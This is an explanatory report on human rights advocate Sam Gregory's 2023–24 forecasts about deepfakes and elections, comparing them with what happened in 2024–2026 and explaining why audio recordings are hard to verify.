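# Sam Gregory on generative AI and the elections of 2024

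## Sam Gregory, WITNESS and what he expected of the 2024 elections

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate who runs WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document and expose abuses. WITNESS began after a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, in 1991. It has since worked in more than 100 countries, according to the Nobel Prize's *Our Planet, Our Future*. Gregory was its program director when it began working on deepfakes in 2018. He became executive director in April 2023, after two decades there, as humanrightsdefenders.blog noted at the time. Between November 2023 and March 2024 he spoke about AI and elections to the US Congress, at a TED conference and in two long interviews. Together, the four statements form a hedged forecast for 2024 that departed from advice he had given for years.

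WITNESS cared about deepfakes because its work depends on people believing video. Footage from its partners has served as evidence in war crimes trials and driven campaigns against police violence. When WITNESS (2018) explained its new interest, it worried, among other things, that perpetrators would reflexively say "That's a deepfake" about incriminating footage. In June of that year it had brought together thirty technologists, researchers and journalists, who disagreed about how afraid to be. Some researchers thought detection would keep up and that people were overstating what the technology could do. Participants closer to platforms and vulnerable communities feared that a single fake of a politician could have huge effects. WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), the report of the meeting, includes a scenario in which someone releases fakes during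 the media blackout that many countries impose just before a vote. One of its observations anticipates most of what Gregory said later: "We should be more worried about the inability to show anything is real."

The slogan was "Prepare, Don't Panic". Gregory later told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that he had explicitly meant it to push back against overhyping. Preparing meant building on the experience of journalists and activists, who were already used to officials calling their footage fake.

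### The terms

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", the AI technique behind it, with "fake" (Internet Health Report). *Democracy in the era of deepfakes* (Stallard, 2023) describes a crude one from March 2022, in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Synthetic media is the neutral term for anything AI has generated or altered, deceptive or not. In his TED talk, *When AI Can Fake Reality, Who Can You Trust?*, Gregory mentioned a harmless example of his own, an Easter bunny picture for his children.

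A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person from a short sample of their voice. PBS's *How AI-Generated Content Is Impacting Elections* (2024) includes one of President Joe Biden, from a robocall that urged Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A cheapfake, which Gregory also calls a "shallow fake", is misleading media made without AI. The Atlantic's *We Haven't Seen the Worst of Fake News* (2022) gives slowed-down footage of the politician Nancy Pelosi as an example.

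The liar's dividend, a term from the law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney, is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-made. After the Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump group, published a compilation of Donald Trump looking unsteady and stumbling over words, Trump replied that the group was using AI.

### The case against panic

For several years Gregory's main message was that people were focusing on the wrong fakes. At an MIT Technology Review event in 2019, he described a video of a person being burned alive. People had reposted it as an event in Ivory Coast, South Sudan, Kenya and Burma, and each time it had incited violence. This took only a false caption, without any AI. He expected deepfakes to get worse, and called that moment "the calm before the storm". But in August 2022, *Shallowfakes are rampant* (Gregory, 2022) still ranked cheapfakes as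 far more widespread and easier to make than deepfakes. He wanted then a way for ordinary users to search for the original of a video inside TikTok, Facebook or YouTube. That December he told The Atlantic that reality was "nowhere near" the disaster scenarios of 2018.

His argument against panic holds even if deepfakes are common. He argues, roughly, that a politician caught on a compromising tape can say AI made it. The public has heard for years that AI can fake anything, and has no way to check. Experts may need several days, and even then may only be able to say that the tape is 90 percent likely to be authentic. Meanwhile, the denial goes unchallenged. Every exaggerated warning about AI makes such denials more believable, so the people raising the alarm contribute to the harm.

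Gregory made a version of this argument to the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019), saying that accepting the "it's a deepfake" excuse too early might create the problem. Groups in Brazilian favelas had told WITNESS that they expected people to use the excuse to dismiss their footage of police violence. The project page for WITNESS's *Prepare, Don't Panic* recommends twelve steps, the first of which is to de-escalate rhetoric, because "our words create many of the harms we fear". Gregory also thought fear of deepfakes gave governments an excuse to restrict speech. He told the Carnegie Council that China had moved early to regulate deepfakes, with rules that left no room for satire, anonymity or speech that offends the government.

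Gregory thought that avoiding panic meant being specific about what the tools could do. In January 2024 he said he would believe someone who feared that a recording was a voice clone, but would doubt a claim that someone had put a politician's face into footage of yesterday's riot, because the tools couldn't do that yet.

Most of the evidence comes from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, the WITNESS service that passes suspect media to volunteer forensic experts. In his written testimony to Congress, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, Gregory (2023) described the liar's dividend as the most prevalent kind of incident in this work. Two months later he put it at "maybe the majority" of cases. He gave no counts. People send clips to forensic experts because somebody disputes them, so the service probably sees a higher share of false denials than occurs in political media at large. The casework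 is decent evidence that powerful people dismiss real media as fake, but it can't show whether alarmist headlines taught them to, or how many voters believed them.

There is also a serious counterargument that the warnings themselves helped. Deepfakes played little part in the US elections of 2018, 2020 and 2022. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) argues that many kinds of alarm together created the conditions that kept malicious deepfakes from affecting the 2020 vote. Aviv Ovadya, a prominent voice on the dangers of synthetic media, told The Atlantic that social media companies had no policies on deepfakes until people raised the alarm.

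NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) offers a simpler explanation, that cruder deception still worked. If that is right, alarm deserves less credit than Meneses gives it. But Ovadya's point still holds, and it is a difficulty for Gregory, who also wanted platforms to prepare but thought they could be persuaded to act without the hype. The years before 2023 can't show whether he was right, because the hype and the preparation came at the same time.

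### From "not worried" to a contributory factor

On 8 November 2023 Gregory testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology. He repeated that past headlines had over-hyped deepfakes, but said that the time to address them had come. He spent most of the rest of his testimony on the technology. He said that ordinary people could now clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, generate an image from a line of text, or swap faces with a celebrity in an app, but that most of them still couldn't make convincing video of a complicated scene. He expected tools to take instructions in plain language, need less source material, and reproduce emotion and background sound, and he expected video to "eventually" advance as audio and images had. He also said that people had recently used AI audio to deceive in Sudan, Slovakia and the UK, but he made no prediction about any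 vote in 2024.

In his TED talk the same month, Gregory said deceptive AI was "not the root of our societal problems" but was likely to contribute to them. He said voice clones were proliferating around elections, and deepfakes had already targeted political leaders in the EU, Turkey and Mexico, as well as US mayoral candidates. He ended by warning that without better access to detection, reliable information about how media is made, and responsibility shared between AI companies and platforms, the world risked becoming a place where it was easy both to fake reality and to dismiss it. He thought people could prevent this.

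He described his change of mind most plainly to the Carnegie Council in January 2024, a week after Bangladesh voted. He recalled that in 2018, 2020 and even 2022 he had been the one who kept saying "I am not worried about the elections." Now he saw "genuine reason to think that this is a contributory factor". What he published in those earlier years also played down the worry about elections, but a little less categorically, and was mostly about where to put the emphasis.

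Part of the reason was cost. Synthetic audio had improved a great deal in the previous 12 to 18 months, and a free or very cheap tool could now produce a fairly realistic imitation of someone's voice from a minute or less of speech.

People were also already making and spreading fakes of politicians. Before Slovakia's election in 2023, a recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote and doubling the price of beer, as the Indian research foundation SPRF (2024) recounts. In Britain, a fabricated clip seemed to show Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, swearing at staff. In Bangladesh, someone faked audio of a candidate. These cases don't show that the fakes changed how people voted, and Gregory didn't claim they did.

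His other reasons concerned who would be able to respond to fakes, so they could hold up even in a year with few of them. In December he had met journalists and fact-checkers from across Asia in Singapore, weeks before votes in Pakistan and Indonesia. They told him that they lacked detection tools, skills and money, and were already seeing AI fakes, mostly audio and images. Meanwhile the platforms had cut their trust and safety teams, the staff who write and enforce rules on harmful content.

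Gregory qualified all of these expectations, describing AI as one factor alongside older kinds of misinformation and the bad behaviour of politicians, many of whom lie from positions of power. "They do not need a deepfake to do that; they just say it," he said. Others were less cautious. A contributor to Nieman Lab made a fake political robocall in under five minutes, for free, and predicted that 2024 would be the year AI would "democratize misinformation" at scale. Gregory had also noticed how cheap fake audio had become. But years of cheapfakes are a good reason to doubt that easy production leads to mass deception, because making something misleading had never been the main difficulty.

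PBS broadcast its interview with Gregory on 14 March 2024. Earlier that year, the fake Biden robocall had gone out, and a party in Indonesia had used AI to make the dead dictator Suharto appear to ask for votes. Gregory told PBS that he was nervous, but he made no new prediction about voting. He worried that panic was driving "hasty actions and a real degradation of trust".

### What he predicted and what he only warned of

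Nearly all the checkable predictions come from the Carnegie interview, several from Gregory's last answer. One concerns provenance, meaning information attached to a media file, or recoverable from it, that shows how someone made and edited the file.

| What Gregory predicted for 2024 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People would use AI-made media in elections, though less than the hype suggested | Almost no known cases, or a flood of them |
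| The bigger problems would lie in societies and their elections, not in AI | A major election in which AI fakes were the main trouble |
| In hindsight, AI would still have been a problem | Broad agreement afterwards that it had done no harm |
| Video would improve during the year, as images and audio had before it | Video tools no better in December than in January |
| Provenance systems would not be in wide use by most of the elections | Platforms showing most voters how media was made |
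| Claiming that real footage was AI-made would get easier | Such denials becoming rare, or the public ignoring them |

The first two forecasts are hard to get wrong. "Less than the hype" gives no number, and almost any year short of catastrophe would fit it. The third is easier to get wrong because it predicts some visible harm. The forecasts about video and provenance are the easiest to check, though neither is about how voters behave.

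Gregory's other statements were warnings and hopes. In his TED talk, he warned of a world in which nobody can tell real from fake, but he attached an "unless" and gave no date, so a calm 2024 could not refute the warning. In his testimony, he relayed a fear from WITNESS's consultations that foreign governments could use these tools to harass journalists and political opponents, without estimating how likely that was. He hoped for some regulatory clarity about how media is made but did not expect it to affect the year's elections. He also said he did not want 2024 to become the year everyone blamed AI for the world's ills.

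He did not predict in any of the four statements that a deepfake would decide an election. He also did not say when video would catch up with audio, only that it would happen "eventually", as he put it in his testimony. By June 2026, campaign ads with AI-generated clips and images were "everywhere" in American races, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

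## What happened in 2024, and how Gregory judged it

### Indonesia

Indonesia voted in February 2024, a few weeks after Gregory made his forecasts. Gregory calls the campaign video of Suharto, who ruled the country until 1998, a "resurrection deepfake", meaning an AI recreation of a dead person, typically for political purposes. He told PBS that the practice had been growing for two or three years. People had used it in Mexico to show dead journalists denouncing state violence, and in the US to recreate victims of the Parkland school shooting.

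Gregory asked who had consented to the video and whether its makers had disclosed what it was. He didn't object that it would fool voters, which makes sense because few Indonesian adults could have thought that Suharto was alive. But consent is an awkward test when the person shown is dead, because Suharto's family might have agreed to the video while the people his government persecuted would have had no say.

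Another well-known use of AI in that election deceived nobody. Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of many human rights abuses, appeared as a likable AI-generated cartoon. He won the election. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the cartoon as a way to soften his image, not as false information.

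### United States

The fake Biden robocall reached thousands of voters two days before New Hampshire's primary on 23 January 2024. It used one of the president's catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told voters to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind it. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, he hired a New Orleans street magician, who spent 20 minutes and $1 making the audio. The call also displayed a false caller ID, according to the League of Women Voters, a civic group that sued over the call.

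In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) based the penalty on a 2009 law about caller ID, so the offence didn't depend on AI. Kramer admitted arranging the call, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). That November a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters, after he failed to appear in court. The League had also sued three companies, which settled. Kramer has refused to pay either the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

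Gregory saw the call as an example of how much easier it is to make a fake than to check one. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI mattered little here. They argue that the call was a fixed recording, so a human impressionist could have made it about as easily, and that it could only work on people who believed the president was phoning to tell them not to vote. Both points are fair, but a consultant who can get a voice for a dollar is more likely to try this than one who has to find an impressionist and trust them to keep quiet. However, PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the stunt, which is odd if cost was what had held people back.

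In early 2024, AI images of Donald Trump with Black voters also circulated, including one at what looked like a Christmas party. People unconnected to his campaign had made them. A careful viewer could have noticed misspelled words on a hat, but Gregory thought teaching people to look for glitches was a mistake, because the tools keep improving. He preferred a routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find other coverage, trace the original. A reverse image search would have led to news coverage of the pictures. Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Brown University who appeared with him on PBS, said someone could have made similar images with basic editing software. She thought they did harm anyway, because people who stop caring whether a picture is real lose a common record of what happened.

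Later, Trump shared images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Two of the images were real photographs of a Trump supporter who is also a Swift fan. Someone looking for glitches would have found none in those two, and might have concluded that the whole set was real.

### India

In India, parties openly made AI versions of their own leaders. In the state of Tamil Nadu, AI recreations of two dead chief ministers, M. Karunanidhi and J. Jayalalithaa, addressed supporters of the parties they had once led. Campaigns also made authorised copies of living politicians and used AI to translate their messages. Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation* cites Harvard Kennedy School researchers who found that millions of Indians saw deepfakes in their feeds, and that political parties made many of these to connect with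 voters rather than to misinform them.

Unusually, there is also some evidence from private messaging. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes a study of 2 million WhatsApp messages in India. Of the 1,858 that had gone viral, fewer than two dozen, or about 1 percent, contained AI-generated content. Ordinary editing still worked well. When the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said that Narendra Modi would not win, someone cut the word "not" out of the video.

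Gregory seems to have said little in public about India's election. His question about who consents on behalf of the dead applies to Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa, but there is no sign that he applied it to them.

### Gregory's verdict, and what came after it

In December 2024 Gregory told WIRED that people had not used deceptive AI at scale in most elections, or in pivotal ways. He added that more cases were reaching WITNESS and that this was no time for complacency.

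The rise in cases is weak evidence that fakes were becoming more common. WITNESS only launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in 2023, and a new service gets more cases as more people hear about it. With so many countries voting in 2024, its users also had more reason to send it clips. Cases could even have fallen while fakes became more common, if journalists had got good detection tools of their own and sent WITNESS fewer clips.

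Gregory gave a similar verdict at the AI for Good summit in July 2025. He saw a steady increase in political deepfakes but no sign that they were destabilising elections, and called the situation "not a nightmare scenario yet", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025). He worried about the growing gap between people's ability to fake something and anyone's ability to prove what was real. The clearest widespread threat, he said, was sexual deepfakes of women.

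Gregory doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about the US midterms of 2026, but his organisation did comment on elections that year. In May, WITNESS (2026) sent the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, a submission about AI in Hungary's election. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had posted a video of a girl mourning a father sent to fight in Ukraine, with a caption saying it might be AI. WITNESS argued that such content can shape opinion even when people know it is synthetic, and that isolated, highly deceptive deepfakes are no longer the main problem. Gregory's colleague shirin anlen, quoted by WITNESS, called AI's role "a structural transformation of the information ecosystem", which is a much bolder claim than Gregory's own verdicts. The submission gives many examples from Hungary but doesn't measure their effect on trust or turnout.

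In the US, the change since 2024 is easier to see. In March 2026, Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described an ad in which James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, seemed to speak to the camera about "radicalised white men". He never filmed it; the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had made it with AI. The day before the midterms, *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* (Badgi, 2026) described deepfakes as increasingly prevalent in elections worldwide. Gregory's warning against complacency looks more justified in 2026 than it did when he gave it.

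### What the counts can and can't measure

Researchers and companies have also tried to count AI use in the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted 78 cases that WIRED had collected. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a science organisation based in Switzerland, built its own database for *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). Simon and Altay quote two more counts, one from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and one from Meta.

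| Who counted | What they found | What a case needed to be included |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 78 uses worldwide, 39 without deceptive intent | WIRED was highly certain that someone had used generative AI |
| IPIE | 215 incidents, in 80% of the 50 countries with competitive national elections | Media had reported it |
| Alan Turing Institute | 16 cases in the UK general election, 11 in the EU and French elections combined | It had gone viral, and researchers had confirmed it |
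| Meta | Under 1% of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms | Fact-checkers had examined it and identified AI |

Kapoor and Narayanan called a case deceptive if someone used AI to make people believe something false. They did not count satire, wrong answers from chatbots, or open uses of AI, such as when a California candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read out. Of the 22 uses by campaigns, 19 seemed meant to improve campaign material rather than to mislead. They first wrote that most AI use wasn't deceptive, and later corrected "most" to "half".

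These numbers depend heavily on WIRED's rules. Its *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information* calls the list "almost certainly an undercount" and says it may favour English over languages such as Khmer or Thai, and video over audio and text, because altered video can be easier to identify. This makes the 78 cases hard to use against Gregory, because he worries most about clips that nobody can show to be real or fake, such as a suspected voice clone in a language that detection tools handle badly. WIRED's rules would exclude such a clip.

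IPIE's most alarming figure is that AI played a harmful role in 69 percent of its incidents. But the panel built its database from media reports, and the lead researcher says in IPIE's press release (2025) that the incidents "were portrayed as" harmful. The figure therefore partly reflects how journalists write about AI, and they have little reason to report that a party used it to translate a leaflet. It doesn't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that half of uses weren't deceptive.

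People also disagree about whether 215 cases is a lot. IPIE called the use of AI widespread. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* refers to "just 215" cases of deepfake disinformation. That is a misreading, because IPIE counted political uses of every kind, and candidates or parties were behind a quarter of them. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combines two trackers and sorts the cases into seven practices, including informing, dissenting, defaming and spoofing, which is probably more useful than arguing about a total.

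The Turing and Meta figures have gaps. A fake that reached a few thousand people in one constituency probably wouldn't count as viral, and Meta's percentage depends on which posts fact-checkers chose to examine and whether they could recognise AI. But other groups also found low shares. AI fakes accounted for 1.35 percent of the 1,695 checks by Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, and about 6 percent of the American examples collected by the News Literacy Project. Together, these figures are good evidence that known AI fakes made up a small part of election misinformation in 2024.

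A count of incidents isn't evidence about votes, because a fake that a million people hear on the eve of a close election counts the same as one that forty people see and laugh at. Even if researchers knew a fake's audience, they would still have to work out how those people would have voted without it. Slovakia's 2023 election shows why this is hard. Simon and Altay cite an analysis by Nadal and Jančárik of the fake recording released before the vote. Distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling probably explain both why the fake spread and why the pro-Russian candidate won, so simply comparing the votes of people who heard it with those of people who didn't would exaggerate its effect.

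For the same reason, a low count doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at UC Berkeley, told Bond (2024) that AI fakes had affected people's thinking, though he didn't think they had changed the outcome of the US election. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) says that missing data rule out firm conclusions, partly because political advertisers disclose so little. Simon and Altay are more confident. They argue that if AI had swayed voters en masse, it would have left traces in polls or turnout. This seems right for a national swing, but a small effect in a local race could easily go unnoticed.

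### The sceptics' argument

Simon and Altay agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that people who worry about AI and elections focus too much on the supply of misinformation. Roughly, they argue that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but it was already cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. AI doesn't make it any easier to get people's attention. People who want misinformation that suits their views can already find plenty, and other people mostly won't see it or won't believe it, so a large increase in supply should change few minds.

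There is strong evidence that changing voters' minds is hard. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, in which Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If well-funded professional campaigns have so little effect, an anonymous deepfake probably won't have much more.

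The argument has limits, some of which the sceptics acknowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan think it may apply best to close, polarised races where voters already have all the misinformation they want. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates. They also say that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy. That is true of the account that posts a fake, but the fake itself can use the voice of someone people already trust. Wardle feared that someone would clone the voice of a local faith leader, who had spent years earning people's trust, and use it to tell them not to bother voting.

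All of this does little to weaken Gregory's main claim, which is that journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups can't reliably show what is real. He doesn't say that deepfakes persuade millions of people. Courts and newsrooms need to know whether a recording is authentic even if it changes no one's vote. Simon and Altay come close to conceding this when they say that the quality of a fake matters less in elections than in deciding guilt in a criminal case. Kapoor and Narayanan list the liar's dividend among AI's real dangers but set it aside because their essay is about misinformation.

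Simon and Altay do discuss this risk and accept that it is real, but they doubt that AI adds much to ordinary lying, and they expect forensics and fact-checking to limit the damage. But that expectation assumes a capacity that Gregory says most of the world lacks. Many ordinary users still lacked it in 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most of the popular chatbots he and his colleagues tested could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves.

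The sceptics' evidence about trust provides a better objection to Gregory. If people decide what to believe mainly by party and by source, proving that a tape is real may not help much either. Simon and Altay note that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but barely change how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. So verification may do more for courts and the historical record than for the result of an election. However, they also cite a meta-analysis covering 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. That is a reason to take Gregory's fear seriously, because a politician who calls a real tape fake appeals to a doubt people already have.

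### Which of his forecasts held

Gregory was right that people would use AI less than the hype suggested, and that the bigger problems would lie elsewhere. In the last weeks of the US campaign, the major false stories were about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, and the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had driven neither. Video improved quickly, as Gregory had expected. Within weeks of his forecast, OpenAI showed Sora, which turns a sentence into up to a minute of video. In July 2025, he still said provenance systems were not widespread enough.

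His forecast that AI would, in hindsight, have been a problem was also correct in a modest sense. The robocall happened, and Simon and Altay note that the Turing researchers found people using AI to incite hate against political figures. But his description of AI as a "contributory factor" is harder to defend if he meant election results, because nobody has shown that AI contributed to any election's result in 2024.

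Gregory forecast that it would get easier to dismiss real footage as AI-made. Of his forecasts, this one is the closest to his main concern and the hardest to check, because the four counts cover only AI-made material and leave out real recordings that someone falsely called fake.

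## Audio recordings: why they were hard to verify and easy to deny

Most of the clips that journalists and fact-checkers send to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force are audio. Several teams of experts analyse a clip separately, and WITNESS then explains the results in plain language, including anything that might have misled the tools. Gregory started the service, but he is no longer WITNESS's executive director, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Gregory*.

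In the service's first two years, 64 percent of its cases were audio recordings, 31 percent were videos and 5 percent were images, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*. The overview doesn't give the total number of cases, but it was probably small, because 23 recordings, 11 videos and two images would produce almost exactly these percentages, and the overview's other percentages also fit a total of 36.

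Audio was also common in a larger count by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, which tracked 133 election deepfakes in 30 countries. GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports AI audio in 69 percent of them and AI video in 55 percent. shirin anlen, who manages WITNESS's Response Force, said in GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for investigative journalists, that four of six cases the service studied closely in 2023 were audio. The guide calls all four fakes, but "suspected fakes" is probably more accurate, because experts judged some of that year's best-known clips to be real.

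### Making a voice clone and checking one

There are two main ways to clone a voice. In text-to-speech, someone uploads recordings of the target and types a message, which the software reads out in the target's voice. In speech-to-speech, they record the message themselves and the software converts their voice into the target's. The forensics researcher Hany Farid has said one minute of speech and a tool costing $5 a month can be enough, which matches what Gregory was saying in January 2024. People can therefore imitate minor election officials who have barely spoken in public, as well as presidents.

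Fake audio gives listeners few clues. A fake video may have a glitch in the face, but with audio, anlen told GIJN, you often need to know the person and how they talk. An odd-sounding voice doesn't prove that a recording is fake, since a real person reading a script under pressure can sound unnatural too. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a report on a commercial detector, cites research in which listeners recognised current synthetic speech as fake about 69 percent of the time.

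Journalists also can't check audio with their best ordinary method, reverse image search. Gregory told PBS that nobody has an equivalent for sound. A photograph usually also shows a place that journalists can compare with a map or other pictures, while a leaked phone call may contain only two voices. In such cases, fact-checkers often have to rely mainly on AI detection tools, anlen and Wojciak write in *TRIED* (2025).

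Developers train these tools on examples of real and synthetic speech so that the software learns the traces that voice generators leave behind. The traces are easy to destroy. Compression can strip out high-frequency traces, and echoes and background noise can hide others. Messaging apps and social media compress shared files, so a clip may have lost much of the evidence by the time it reaches an expert. Detection is also harder when people talk over each other or when a recording mixes real and cloned voices.

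Experts can also compare voices. They collect authentic recordings of the person, build a model of that voice, and measure how far each part of the disputed clip departs from it. This helps with politicians, who usually have hours of speeches online. It did not help in a case involving a local journalist from Venezuela, because there were too few public recordings to compare.

### Sudan, West Africa and India

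In his TED talk, Gregory described three audio clips that people were calling deepfakes. The first came from Sudan. Experts tested it with software trained on more than a million examples of synthetic speech, and Gregory said they showed "almost without a shadow of a doubt" that it was authentic. The clip appears to be the recording described in Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). In May 2023, a Twitter account belonging to Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, leader of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, posted a message in his voice amid rumours that he was dead. Rest of World gives a slightly more cautious verdict, "very likely authentic".

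Even a conclusive test for traces of AI would not have shown whether Dagalo was alive, because such a test can't date a recording. An old recording of him would also have passed. To know whether he was alive, people still had to check what he said against recent events.

The experts couldn't reach a conclusion about the West African clip, because it came from Twitter and had background noise. WITNESS describes a similar case, perhaps the same one, in which detection tools failed on a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures because of its low quality, heavy compression and background music.

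The Indian case involved two audio clips, but Gregory told the TED audience about only one, a leaked clip of a politician. He said experts had found it at least partly real despite the man's "loud and fast claims" that it was AI. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in Tamil Nadu, released a 26-second clip with poor sound in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Days later Annamalai released a clearer 56-second clip in which Thiagarajan seemed to disparage his party and praise the BJP. Thiagarajan called the recordings fabricated.

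Rest of World sent both clips to the Response Force, and three teams tested them.

| Team | First clip (alleged corruption) | Second clip (praise for the BJP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
| University of Naples Federico II | Matches his voice at first, then departs from it, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
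| Reality Defender, a detection company | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The Naples team compared the clips with 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiagarajan's speeches on YouTube. That is far more than most people could supply, but the team still couldn't tell whether the first clip was authentic.

The case is a good example of how hard audio is to check, but a weaker example of a politician lying about a real tape. The description "partly real" doesn't distinguish between the clips. The teams agreed that the second clip was authentic, so his denial of it was probably false. But nobody authenticated the clip with the corruption allegation, and he may have been telling the truth about that one.

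Later cases raised the same problems with higher stakes. In Cambodia, a leaked recording seemed to capture a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some tools couldn't analyse it because they didn't support Khmer, according to anlen's *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (2025), and noise and compression made detection harder still. In another Sudanese case, military leaders seemed to order attacks on civilians over a walkie-talkie. The tools failed because their developers hadn't trained them on radio transmissions.

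Detection tools do sometimes work on leaked calls. During India's 2024 election, people shared a recording of a supposed conversation between the politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee. Logically Facts and WITNESS both found strong signs of AI, although overlapping voices made the analysis harder.

### Filmed events, then and now

Before Ghana's 2024 election, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's candidate for vice president, promised small-scale miners that the government would return the excavators it had seized. The promise was highly controversial because illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers. When a video of the speech went viral, his campaign dismissed it as doctored.

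The clip was much easier to check than a leaked call. Other people had filmed the speech from different angles, and his words were the same in every version. He spoke to a crowd with a sign language interpreter beside him, though two interpreters consulted by a Ghanaian broadcaster disagreed about what the signs meant. Four expert teams found no evidence of AI manipulation, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah's article for WITNESS. Only two of the teams used detection tools, but all four pointed out that AI couldn't yet generate a whole body from several angles with lips, sound and hands in sync.

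Gregory had reasoned the same way in January 2024 about a politician's face in riot footage. This was sensible at the time, and he added the qualifier "as of now". But a verdict based on what AI can't do becomes unreliable once AI can do it. In 2025 Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2, which generate longer scenes with matching movement, speech and background detail. That year people circulated fake footage of missile strikes during the war between Israel and Iran. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes realistic synthetic video as the new default.

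Many detectors handle such scenes badly because they are designed to analyse faces, and footage of an explosion may not contain any. Ghana's other advantage remains, since faking a public event that dozens of strangers filmed on their own phones is still harder than faking a single clip. But someone who has only one video of an event is now in much the same position as someone with a leaked tape. Even so, Wojciak and anlen described audio as the most common and most challenging type of AI manipulation in the service's 2025 cases.

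### How often people deny real recordings

In January 2024, Gregory said false denials made up "maybe the majority" of the Response Force's cases. Agunwa and Cobbinah put the share at a third for 2024 as a whole. According to WITNESS's end-of-year analysis, many of these cases involved leaked conversations.

The lower figure doesn't show that false denials became rarer. Gregory gave a rough estimate in an interview and included anyone who dismissed real footage, while Agunwa and Cobbinah counted politicians. The year also had many elections, and if journalists sent in more suspected fakes, the share of denials could have fallen even if their number rose. If the service had about 36 cases in two years, a third of one year's cases is probably a dozen at most, so a few unusual ones could change the percentage a lot.

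A well-known example from outside the casework is Donald Trump's false claim in August 2024 that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at an airport in Detroit. Many people had been there and filmed it, so journalists could refute him quickly. If the evidence had been a single recording of a private conversation, refuting him might have taken days or been impossible.

In Ghana, Opoku Prempeh's team went silent after the experts reported their findings, which suggests that a false denial can fail when somebody checks it. Nobody measured how many Ghanaians believed the denial before then or kept believing it afterwards. Wojciak and anlen write that false claims of AI use are now rising even faster than AI manipulation, but they give no figures.

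Detection tools can make the problem worse. Online detectors wrongly labelled a real video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar, as fake. Gregory told Congress that members of the public using such tools had added to doubts about real footage. A politician who wants to deny a tape may only need to try several free detectors until one labels it fake.

### How accurate the tools are

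Gregory has repeatedly estimated that detection tools are about 85 to 90 percent accurate, though he hasn't always meant the same thing. He testified to Congress that this was the best people could expect with several techniques combined. In his TED talk, he put the best case at 85 to 95 percent. Later, in WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024), he gave 85 to 90 percent as the confidence that most tools on the market could offer.

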